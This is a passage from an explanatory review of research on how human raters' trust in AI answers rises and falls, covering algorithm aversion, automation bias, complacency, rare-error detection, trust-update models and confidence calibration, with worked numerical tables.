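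But these shares seem to include trials where the participant was already right and the AI agreed, not only trials where the two disagreed. The totals behind them, 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, are close to the number of all easy trials with AI advice. A participant who already agreed with the AI would naturally keep the same answer, and that would count as a rejection.

Most of the cadets' apparent aversion could come from cadets who were already right and had no reason to change their answers. The advice was correct in about half of their trials, or roughly 258, and the study counts 229 rejections. At the cadets' practice-round accuracy of 77%, about 200 of those rejections would come from cadets who were already right, and about 30 from cadets who were wrong and ignored good advice. The second number is probably higher, because the later images were on screen for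 only 7 to 10 seconds, which would make mistakes more likely.

The automation bias figures have the same problem in reverse. When only incorrect advice is counted, cadets followed about 8% of it and the public about 18%.

Even when people do reject good advice, they may not distrust its source. Someone who misreads the shape of a wing may look again, see the same thing and reject correct advice from anybody. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. But in both of their samples, people changed their answer about as often on the advice of a human analyst as on that of an AI system, which gives little reason to think that they were averse to algorithms in particular.

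### When raters do not know who wrote the answer

None of these experiments trained a model on people's judgments, and their participants usually knew which advice or text came from a machine, which raters in training pipelines often do not. In preference comparisons, both answers usually come from AI, so a general dislike of AI does not favour either one. That dislike could matter more in relabelling, where a human answer may be compared with an AI one, but only if the rater can tell them apart.

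Without labels, Zhu's workers mostly could not tell which text was human. They identified it about half the time for rephrasing and persuasion, and 57% of the time for summaries. Labels on summaries moved choices by about 19 points in either direction. If a rater's guess has as much influence as a label, the effects of the 57% of guesses that are right and the 43% that are wrong mostly cancel out, and the AI summaries lose less than 3 points.

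Raters who read model output every day may be better at guessing which answers an AI wrote. Careless human answers would also make guessing easier, and the human writers in Ye and colleagues' experiment were working in a hurry. But relabelling gradually fills the dataset with AI-written answers, so more of the later comparisons are between two AI answers. Unless raters get better at recognising AI text, their aversion to AI authorship should weaken from round to round.

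Raters also have to notice an error before it can lower their confidence. Dietvorst's participants saw the true result after each prediction, but raters seldom do, so they notice only the mistakes they can recognise themselves. An early model's obvious mistakes could make raters suspicious of later answers that are too difficult to check, although their confidence can recover with more experience.

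### Answers that are hard to follow

A rater may also reject an answer because it is hard to follow, whoever wrote it. Antoniou's experiment gives some indirect evidence of this. On the questions with clear mathematical answers, three of the five answers were correct. Participants who knew the source judged 2.2 of the five correct on average. Those who knew nothing about the source judged only about 1.7 correct, and they cannot have been reacting to an AI label.

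No answer to these questions, including the correct ones, convinced more than 53% of participants. One question was what would happen to the price of apples, originally 100, after a 24% tax on fruit. The answer shown, "between 100 and 124", is right if sellers absorb part of the tax, but someone who simply adds 24% would mark it wrong.

Irlenbusch describes a 2020 experiment by Schmidt and colleagues in which people classified film reviews with help from an AI system that could highlight keywords or show its confidence. This extra information could reduce trust when the system's reasoning looked unintuitive. However, participants were reacting to the reasons behind a simple classification, not to a long answer on an unfamiliar subject. Ye and colleagues suggest a more relevant explanation, that complexity put raters off in the second round, but they did not test it. A researcher could test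 it by showing raters the same correct answer in plain and technical wording, labelling each version as human-written in some cases and AI-written in others.

Raters can be right to reject an answer they cannot follow when wrongly accepting it would do much more harm than wrongly rejecting it. But a rater who always rejects such answers will wrongly reject more of them as the model improves. If the number of improvements in every 100 such answers rose from 60 to 80, the number of wrong rejections would rise from 60 to 80 too.

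## Why people stop checking machines that are usually right

Raters may accept some wrong answers because the model's previous answers were good and they have stopped checking. Psychologists studied this habit in aviation long before chatbots existed, under the names complacency (checking a machine less) and automation bias (following its output without checking it).

### How limited attention leads to both

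Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they act on a machine's wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they do nothing because the machine gave no warning. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports an example of errors of commission. People judging résumés showed little bias on their own, but when a simulated AI system made severely biased recommendations, they followed its picks about 90% of the time.

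A rater with a fact-checking assistant can reject a true sentence that the assistant wrongly flagged or pass a false one that it missed. A rater who works alone gets no such warnings, so the greater risk is trusting the model that wrote the answer and checking its work less carefully.

Researchers had mostly treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems until Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), argued that they overlap and that both involve attention. People doing several tasks give less attention to the one a machine is handling, and may miss evidence that the machine is wrong. The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either, which fits the failure of the warning in Peters and Scharlau's experiment.

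*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is the classic demonstration of complacency. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They also had to notice any malfunction the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed either low or high for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

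After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine had variable reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. People therefore became complacent about a routine with a good record only when they also had other tasks to do.

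Raters may have to judge an answer's accuracy, tone, safety and length in under a minute. These demands could compete for attention as steering the simulated aircraft did, though the comparison is loose because they all concern the same text. A rater who judges many answers in a row from one model also sees fairly steady quality, which is closer to the experiment's constant condition than to its variable one. The experiment shows how attention lapses over a few sessions, but it doesn't include a feedback loop, because the simulator's automation did not learn from the people watching it.

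### When errors become rare

People can also miss more errors simply because errors are rare, even when no machine is involved. This is called the low-prevalence effect, and the evidence for it comes mostly from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

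For a rater, the target is a mistake in an answer, and mistakes become rarer as models improve.

People miss rare targets mainly because they need more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was 1.8 standard deviations higher on average, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (*d′*) did not reliably change. A rater who became this reluctant to report mistakes would accept answers too readily, but could still tell good ones from bad. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished.

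Attempts to reduce the effect also suggest that people's threshold for saying yes shifts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods and only one helped people find more rare targets. That method mixed in short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each judgement. People then also reported more targets that were not there, as we would expect if they had become more willing to say yes but no better at telling whether a target was present.

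Some of this shift is justified, since a rater should be more lenient when fewer answers are bad. But people may also look at less of the material. Eye-tracking studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people looked at fewer objects in each image when targets were rare. Raters might similarly skip paragraphs in a long answer and miss any mistakes in them. Discernment might therefore fall more in long texts than in pictures.

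Whether raters would shift in this direction depends partly on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift, by about one standard deviation, when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Raters seldom get such feedback. In some tasks without it, people shift the other way. When Levari and colleagues, whose work Caruso's team reviews, had people sort items into categories and made one category rarer, people stretched that category to include items they would previously have left out.

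A rater who rarely sees a false claim might start treating a clumsy sentence or a missing caveat as a serious error, and would then wrongly reject more answers as the model improved. In visual search, withholding feedback has usually weakened the low-prevalence effect without reversing it, but *Hip fracture or not?* found a reversal among non-experts. They became more willing to report a fracture on an X-ray when fractures were rare, while experts became less willing. How common fractures were did not affect how well either group could tell them from healthy hips.

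The closest test with written material is Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking The Human*. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks, and attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. The security company Kaspersky notes that the sample was only 33 people, all students. Spotting a dangerous email is also different from following an explanation and finding the false step.

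In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, summarised in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They missed false statements and missing information about equally often. Testing whether they missed errors because errors were rare would require comparing physicians who saw many errors with physicians who saw few. Without that comparison, applying the low-prevalence effect to raters of long AI answers is still an extrapolation from studies of pictures and emails.

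### A test of early success

If a good record makes people check less, people who see an AI system start well should miss more of its later mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025; final version in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, 2026), Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested this with 2,784 online workers in the United States.

Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted from it, and the participant had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared these figures themselves, modelling the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables. Experts had already worked out the correct figures, which served as gold labels.

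The experiment varied three things at random. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Some participants could reject a suggestion with a click, while others also had to type the correct figure. Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. Beck and colleagues then measured performance on the other seven suggestions, which were the same for everyone and included three correct and four wrong ones.

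Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how likely participants were to accept wrong ones later. This counts against the simple account that early success makes people complacent. The sample was large enough that a strong effect should have been visible, and the result stayed the same when the researchers left out people who had given the same answer to all ten tables.

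We can learn much less from the experiment about a rater who has seen hundreds of good answers. Three successes are few, and any false sense of security they created might not have lasted, because more than half of the later suggestions were wrong. Participants who missed the early mistakes could not have been alerted by them. Participants also had only one task, and people in the flight simulator did not become complacent under that condition either. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the session may have been too short to show effects that build up over time.

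In *Bias in the Loop*, participants who had to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions, so they accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer correct ones. The abstract emphasises the accepted errors, but overall accuracy was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra work therefore seems to have made people more willing to accept suggestions but no worse at judging them.

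A similar problem could arise in relabelling. If raters must explain every rejection but can accept with one click, they will let some proposals into the dataset because accepting them is less work. The acceptance rate would rise as soon as the developer introduced the rule, even if the raters trusted the model no more than before. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the proposals and another correct the rejected ones.

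Prior attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more negative views accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct ones. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views of AI.

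The sceptics' higher accuracy doesn't mean that developers should hire sceptics. Four of the seven suggestions in Beck's experiment were wrong, so rejecting more suggestions, even indiscriminately, would tend to raise accuracy. If a sceptic rejected 5 percentage points more of both the wrong and the correct suggestions, accuracy would rise by about 0.7 points. If 90% of the suggestions had been correct, the same habit would lower accuracy by 4 points. The real sceptics may also have been better at telling wrong suggestions from correct ones, but their higher accuracy alone doesn't show this. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people might explain the difference.

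The bonus had no meaningful effect. Participants may already have been doing their best, or the prize may have been too small and too hard to win. The type of mistake mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules. On one table, where the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone without specialist knowledge, only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Much of what looks like misplaced trust or distrust in this experiment may therefore be due to the difficulty of the task.

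### Fewer errors, but a larger share missed

A rater can miss a larger share of errors and still accept fewer of them if the AI makes fewer errors. Suppose that 20 of every 100 answers are wrong in an early round and the rater accepts 20% of those, so four errors get through. In a later round, only 2 of every 100 answers are wrong, but the rater's false acceptance rate has risen to 50%, so one error gets through.

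| | Early round | Later round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers per 100 | 20 | 2 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 20% | 50% |
| Errors accepted | 4 | 1 |
| Errors caught | 16 | 1 |

Even a rater who accepted everything in the later round would let through only 2 errors, half as many as the careful rater let through in the early round. If the errors are about equally harmful and the answers are for immediate use, this is reassuring, because the model's improvement has prevented more errors than the rater's checking caught.

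A fall in the rate of accepted errors to a quarter of its early level is less reassuring if the remaining errors do more harm. For the same number of answers, total harm rises if the remaining errors are, on average, more than four times as harmful as the early ones. This could happen if people start asking a better model about drug doses, which they would never have asked its predecessor about. Even at the lower error rate, a company that produces ten times as many answers in the later round will have 2.5 times as many accepted errors as before.

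The rater may also keep the same habits after the conditions that justified them change. If the next model is used on an unfamiliar subject and 20 answers in 100 are wrong again, a rater who still accepts half of the wrong ones will let through 10 instead of 4.

When raters' verdicts become training data, the kind of error they accept can matter more than the number. Four unrelated errors don't push the next model in a consistent direction. But if the one remaining error is always the same, such as the earlier mistaken description of a random forest, and many raters accept it because it sounds right, the training data repeatedly reward it and the next model may make it more often. Counting the errors accepted in the current round would not reveal this.

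The higher rate in the example may not come from complacency either, because the 18 errors that disappeared may have been the easiest to find.

### When it is reasonable to check less

Checking takes time, and it finds fewer errors as the model improves. Suppose checking an answer takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors. If 20 answers in 100 are wrong, checking all of them takes about half an hour for each error caught. If only 2 are wrong, it takes more than five hours per error caught. Unless each error would do enough harm to justify five hours' work, a sensible person would check less often, or check only the answers where a mistake would matter.

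For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. The users said they adjusted how much they checked according to the stakes, the time they had and how well the system had been doing. One reported handing work over after seeing the system do a good job, while another said they would not use an AI answer directly for a high-priority task.

A rater paid by the item saves time by checking less, while somebody else bears the harm when a wrong answer gets through. Checking less can therefore be reasonable for the rater but bad for the developer. Consistent with this, Beck's participants rejected fewer suggestions because rejecting them meant more typing. But the bonus, which should have made care more worthwhile, had no effect.

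If people check less for good reasons, they should still check high-stakes answers more often than trivial ones, and they should start checking again when errors become more common. They should also be less confident in answers they have barely checked than in ones they have checked carefully.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' main experiment, 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a fault that made it fail an automatic check, and in two it had a silent fault that the check did not detect. Participants knew that code could pass the check and still be wrong. They still missed 43 of the 71 silent faults with recorded outcomes, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

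This is hard to reconcile with a deliberate decision to accept some risk, because half of the code that passed the check at first was wrong. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and in the second half they caught 51% of silent faults, up from 28%. The improvement could be a sensible response to learning that the agent was less reliable than it had seemed, or it could come from practice. But their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

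Participants' renewed attention after a visible failure may also have been brief. They caught 50% of silent faults in the task straight after the failure, but only 9% when one correct piece of code came in between. A single success is weak evidence that an agent has become reliable, so the drop looks more like wandering attention than a calculated decision. However, the 9% is one fault caught out of 11, from six people, and overall participants caught about 40% of silent faults both before and after the visible failure.

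Studies of code reviewers who approve more and comment less over time cannot show on their own whether the reviewers are checking too little, because better code would justify the same change. A stronger test would vary the error rate and the harm from each error separately, tell raters what the harm would be, and include planted errors that are equally hard to spot throughout. If raters kept catching the harmful errors and let only trivial ones through, their reduced checking would be reasonable. If they missed both kinds equally often, the developer would have reason to make them check more closely, but only on answers where a mistake would do serious harm. For example, it could ask for the raters' own judgement before showing them the AI's.

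## How each success and failure changes the next judgement

A rater's trust in a model can shift after every answer, rising when the answer proves right and falling when it proves wrong. Some researchers track these shifts by asking people after each trial, instead of once at the end, how much they trust a machine. The experiments of this kind described below lasted from about half an hour to three days, and none trained a model on the participants' verdicts.

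### Recovery after a fault

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a classic experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked well and fell sharply after each of two pump faults, on trials 26 and 40.

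Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, report that trust recovers gradually after a temporary fault. If the fault is permanent, trust keeps falling until operators understand the problem and learn to work around it. When an unreliable machine improves, trust does not fully recover. Lee and See suggest that operators who have switched to manual control no longer see the automatic system working, so they can't tell that it has improved.

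Unlike those operators, raters still see the work they reject. But a rater who wrongly rejects a good answer and never learns of the mistake may remember the answer as another failure by the model, which would make the next rejection more likely.

### What one trial does to trust

Yang and colleagues' own experiment measured these changes in more detail. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then completed 40 memory trials. In each trial, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw a recommendation from an automated aid and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant's group.

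| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust by roughly three times as much as right advice raised it. The size of the drop also depended on whether the participant's final answer was right. Trust fell by 5.0 points when participants gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice, but by only 3.7 when they ignored wrong advice and were right. Right advice raised trust more when it corrected a participant's mistake than when the participant had already been right, which is a contrast effect. Wrong advice also seemed to lower trust more when the participant had been right at first, but that difference could be due to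 chance.

This suggests that a rater loses less trust in a model after catching an error in time than after accepting one that a supervisor later points out. It also suggests that a rater's trust grows little when the model is right about things the rater already knows. Trust could grow more when the model is right about harder subjects, but only if the rater finds out that it was right.

### First impressions and late errors

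*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) tested whether early experience has a lasting effect. In one part of the experiment, 88 people played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against another person, with advice from an algorithm trained to exploit patterns in human play. After each round they could see how their own choice and the algorithm's would have done. The more often the algorithm's advice would have won in the first five rounds, the less often people tended to reject it afterwards (a correlation of −0.29). People who received more bad advice early on also tended to reject more advice later, but this link was clear only when the researchers counted at least the first 15 rounds as early.

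Players did not use the advice more as the game went on. When it contradicted their first choice, they rejected it 49% of the time in the first half and 51% in the second. The gap between players who rejected a lot of advice and those who rejected little also widened. However, always following the advice would have raised the share of rounds won only from 31% to 35%, or about two extra wins in 50, which few players would notice. Gill and colleagues cite six other studies in which people relied on an algorithm more after seeing it make accurate predictions.

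Players also judged the algorithm more strictly than themselves. After following its advice, they rejected the next piece of advice 21% of the time if they had won, 28% if they had drawn and 33% if they had lost. After rejecting its advice, they rejected the next piece about as often if they had won (55%) as if they had drawn (56%), and less often only if they had lost (39%).

Trust may be hard to build after a very bad start. The blog post *most people dont trust automation and it gets worse*, by one of the researchers involved, describes an experiment in which a system's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials. Trust fell throughout, even once the system was always right. One suggested explanation is that people had learned early that the recommendations were not worth considering. In another experiment, trust increased as reliability rose from 70% to 100%. Raters may therefore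 notice a model's progress if it starts out reasonably good, but not if it starts out wrong half the time.

The evidence that late errors damage trust more than early ones is weaker than it looks. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI system had classified, either for military security or to protect children on social media. Most participants saw one false alarm, which was mild or severe and came at the start, at the end or at a random point. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.11 after an early error and 3.01 after a late one. It was lowest, at 2.72, when the late error was severe.

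In the military setting, a severe error on the last image lowered trust by about 0.85 points compared with no error. In the social media setting, no such comparison was statistically significant. Freel and colleagues also found no significant difference between a severe error at the start and the same error at the end, the comparison that tests timing directly. They asked about trust only once, after the last image, so a lower rating after a late error could reflect a reaction that would soon have faded.

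In another experiment, the order of successes and failures made little difference. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots*, showed 900 people sequences of eight successes and failures and asked whether they would count on the next result being a success. The sequences were the same but were described as an AI system's stock predictions, a human's predictions or rolls of dice. Replacing a mostly unsuccessful record with a mostly successful one raised the share of people who counted on a success by 56 percentage points for AI, 61 for humans and 30 for dice. Moving the successes towards the end of the sequence had almost no effect for AI or humans. People therefore seem to learn from an AI system's record much as they do from a person's. But these participants saw each record all at once and had lost nothing from the failures.

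### Adding up the record

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe this kind of learning with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, determine its shape. They stand for the accumulated evidence for and against the machine, and predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

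trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success the person sees adds *w* to *a*, and each failure adds *v* to *b*. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent the person's attitude before any experience. Suppose *a* is 6, *b* is 2, *w* is 1 and *v* is 3. Trust is then 6/8, or 0.75. A success would raise it to 7/9, or 0.78, while a failure would lower it to 6/11, or 0.55. Someone with far more experience, whose *a* is 96 and *b* is 32, also has a trust of 0.75, but the same failure would lower it only to 0.73. Trust therefore becomes steadier with experience. The order of events does not affect the final level of trust, which fits Herold and colleagues' results better than it fits a strong effect of first impressions.

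If the machine is right with a constant probability *r* and the person sees every result, trust eventually settles at

*rw* / (*rw* + (1 − *r*)*v*)

With equal weights this is simply *r*, the machine's true reliability. If failures weigh more than successes, trust settles below it.

Guo and Yang tested the formula on 39 people who had each spent about an hour watching for threats in images from four simulated drones. The drones gave alerts that were sometimes wrong, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The formula's predictions missed the ratings by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's earlier model. The fitted weight was generally larger for failures than for successes. Some people's trust swung up and down in ways the formula could not predict, and four people reported very low trust almost throughout.

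A failure can change trust more than a success even when both have equal weight. At a trust of 0.75, trust can fall by 0.75 but rise by only 0.25, so with equal weights the formula lowers trust three times as much after a failure as it raises it after a success. The three-to-one ratio in Yang and colleagues' experiment therefore does not prove that people gave failures three times the weight.

### When raters miss most of the errors

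Guo and Yang assume that people see every result immediately, but raters will probably count any error they miss as a success. Extending the formula to missed errors shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a failure weighs three times as much as a success.

| Share of errors the rater sees | Long-run trust | Compared with the true 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.75 | Too low |
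| 50% | 0.86 | Too low |
| 36% | 0.90 | About right |
| 20% | 0.94 | Too high |
| 0% | 1.00 | Too high |

A rater who notices every error ends up trusting the model too little, while one who notices only a fifth of them ends up trusting it too much, because 98 of every 100 answers look right. Trust shifts from too low to too high when the rater notices fewer than about 36% of the errors. That threshold would be about 33% if the rater ignored unnoticed errors instead of counting them as successes.

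The same way of learning could therefore produce both algorithm aversion and over-acceptance. The original aversion experiments, which revealed every error, correspond to the top row of the table. Raters of long answers on unfamiliar subjects may be closer to the bottom. If later models make subtler mistakes, a rater could move down the table from round to round and go from trusting too little to trusting too much without any change in temperament.

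The exact figures depend on how much more a failure weighs than a success, and a factor of three may be too high. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, average trust after the last trial was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. All three are below the true reliability, as the formula predicts when people see every error, but a failure would need only about 1.4 to 2 times the weight of a success to produce them. This estimate is rough because people's starting attitudes still matter after 40 trials. With a factor of two, the rater in the illustration would start to trust the model too much if they saw fewer than about 53% of its errors, so over-acceptance would happen more easily.

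Raters can also see errors that are not there. Suppose the rater who spots a fifth of the real errors also mistakes 5% of the right answers for wrong ones. Long-run trust then falls from 0.94 to about 0.83, below the answers' true accuracy of 0.90. If answers become harder to follow as their errors become harder to spot, the errors raters imagine could cancel out the effect of those they miss. A careful rater might allow for missed errors. A rater who knows they usually catch one error in five, and has caught two in 100 answers, should conclude that there were about ten.

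To test the account, researchers could give several groups the same few hundred answers, 90% of them right, and randomly vary how many of the errors they reveal after each verdict. Participants would regularly estimate the percentage of right answers. This is easier to compare with the true figure than a trust rating, since a rating of 75 out of 100 need not mean that someone expects 75% of answers to be right. All groups would then judge one more set of answers without feedback. If the account is correct, people who saw most of the errors should estimate below 90% and reject more good answers in the final set, while people who saw few should estimate above 90% and accept more bad ones. If the groups did not differ, or if imagined errors explained their estimates better, the account would be wrong or at least incomplete.

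Complacency could also reinforce itself, because a rater who checks less finds fewer errors and so trusts the model more. Lee and See describe this loop, citing a 1996 study by Muir and Moray for the claim that people monitor highly trusted automation less. That study is uncertain evidence, because FORRT's replication database entry, *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, lists one attempt to repeat it, which failed.

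### Rising trust in a writing assistant

In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) tracked people's trust in a language model from one exchange to the next. They asked 302 people to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words in up to 30 minutes, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Before each new request, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model to support them.

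Trust rose by an average of 0.111 points per turn, or about half a point over the average of 4.67 turns per person. Park and colleagues classed 76.5% of participants as stable, meaning their ratings never moved two or more points from where they began. Another 15.6% finished at least two points higher, and only 1% finished at least two points lower. Those whose trust rose had started at 4.0 on average, while the stable group had started at about 6.0 and had little room to rise. Some of the increase may therefore come from people whose first rating was unusually low for them.

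Over the same turns, participants' confidence that they could complete the task alone fell by 0.115 points per turn. A rater who experienced both changes would have two reasons to defer to the model.

The hidden-error account predicts that trust will rise in a task like this, because nobody told participants whether the model's suggestions were good. But we would also expect trust to rise if the suggestions were good, and the study did not measure whether the trust was deserved. The study covers a single session with one unchanging model, so it cannot show whether trust would keep rising over several rounds of training.

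### When a new model replaces the old one

Guo and Yang's formula also assumes that the machine's ability stays constant, but in repeated feedback the model changes every round. If raters carry over evidence from earlier models, their trust will lag behind the current model's ability. For example, if a rater judges 500 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, notices every error and gives failures triple weight, trust will settle at 0.75. If the next model is right 98% of the time, trust would eventually rise to 0.94. But it would be only 0.78 after 100 of the new model's answers and 0.84 after 500, so a third model could arrive before trust had caught up with the second.

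People may forget old evidence faster than this. In Lee and Moray's data, the effect of a fault faded over later trials. Raters who know that the model is new might also start afresh, but they might then judge it too early. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), participants judged a simulated robot's reliability before they had seen enough evidence. A batch of 25 answers is weak evidence even when the rater spots every error, because a model that is right 90% of the time will make at most one mistake in about a quarter of such batches.

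An update can also introduce errors where raters have not learned to check for them. Bansal and colleagues argued in 2019 that updating an AI system to a more accurate version can make the person and the system less accurate together, if the new version makes errors in cases where the person had learned to trust the old one. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right.

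Suppose an early model makes ten errors in 100 answers, all in arithmetic. The rater has learned to check the sums and catches 80% of arithmetic errors but only 10% of other errors. The next model makes six errors, one in arithmetic and five in its citations.

| | Old model | New model, errors moved | New model, errors in the same place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic errors | 10 | 1 | 6 |
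| Citation errors | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Compatibility with the old model | – | 94% | 100% |
| Errors the rater accepts | 2.0 | 4.7 | 1.2 |

The new model makes fewer errors, but the rater misses more than twice as many as before. If all six of its errors had been in sums that the old model got wrong, the rater would have missed fewer than before. The rater's general level of trust need not have changed, and testing the rater with more arithmetic mistakes would not reveal the problem.

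Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates in three tasks, predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. They proposed penalising new errors during retraining, which can reduce accuracy. Their systems sorted cases into categories, and new errors are harder to identify when a language model writes long answers. Ye and colleagues retrained from the original pre-trained model after relabelling. Doing this each round might cause a greater change in which errors the model makes than continuing from the previous round's model, but they did not measure this.

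## How confident wording, length and polish affect acceptance

A rater's verdict depends partly on how the answer is written. An answer can sound certain, run to several paragraphs and use the right technical terms whether or not it is correct. Raters who treat these features as signs of accuracy will accept some answers they should reject.

### Calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which they give an 80% chance of rain. Models and raters can face the same test whenever they attach a confidence to an answer. Suppose someone does this for 100 answers:

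| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 90% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps, weighting each row by its share of the answers. Here it is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20, or 9 points. It does not show whether the person was too confident or too doubtful.

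A well-calibrated person can still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the example, 66 answers were right, so someone who gave every answer 66% confidence would have a calibration error of zero but wouldn't know which answers to accept. Researchers often measure the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the person gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

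A model's internal confidence, the confidence its wording conveys, and the rater's confidence in their verdict can all differ. Internal confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer, which users normally don't see. A model might give its answer a 50% chance of being right but state it without qualification, leaving a rater 90% sure that accepting it is correct.

### What models know and what people think they know

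In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured the difference between a model's internal confidence and people's confidence in its answers. Each of 301 people saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from models that are now old, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answering multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o answering trivia questions.

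In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 people saw explanations that the models had been told to write so that they sounded sure, somewhat sure or unsure. The researchers then examined the effect of wording that matched the model's internal confidence.

| Model and measure | Model's internal confidence | People, ordinary wording | People, matched wording |
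| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

When answers used ordinary wording, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right ones from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence distinguished the two fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the answers' accuracy.

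Some of this overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so GPT-4o got 63% of its questions right in the experiment but 85% of the larger set they came from. Someone with a fair idea of its usual accuracy would have overrated it here. But PaLM 2 was about as accurate on the chosen questions as on the full set, and people's calibration was worst for that model. The choice of questions also doesn't explain the low AUC.

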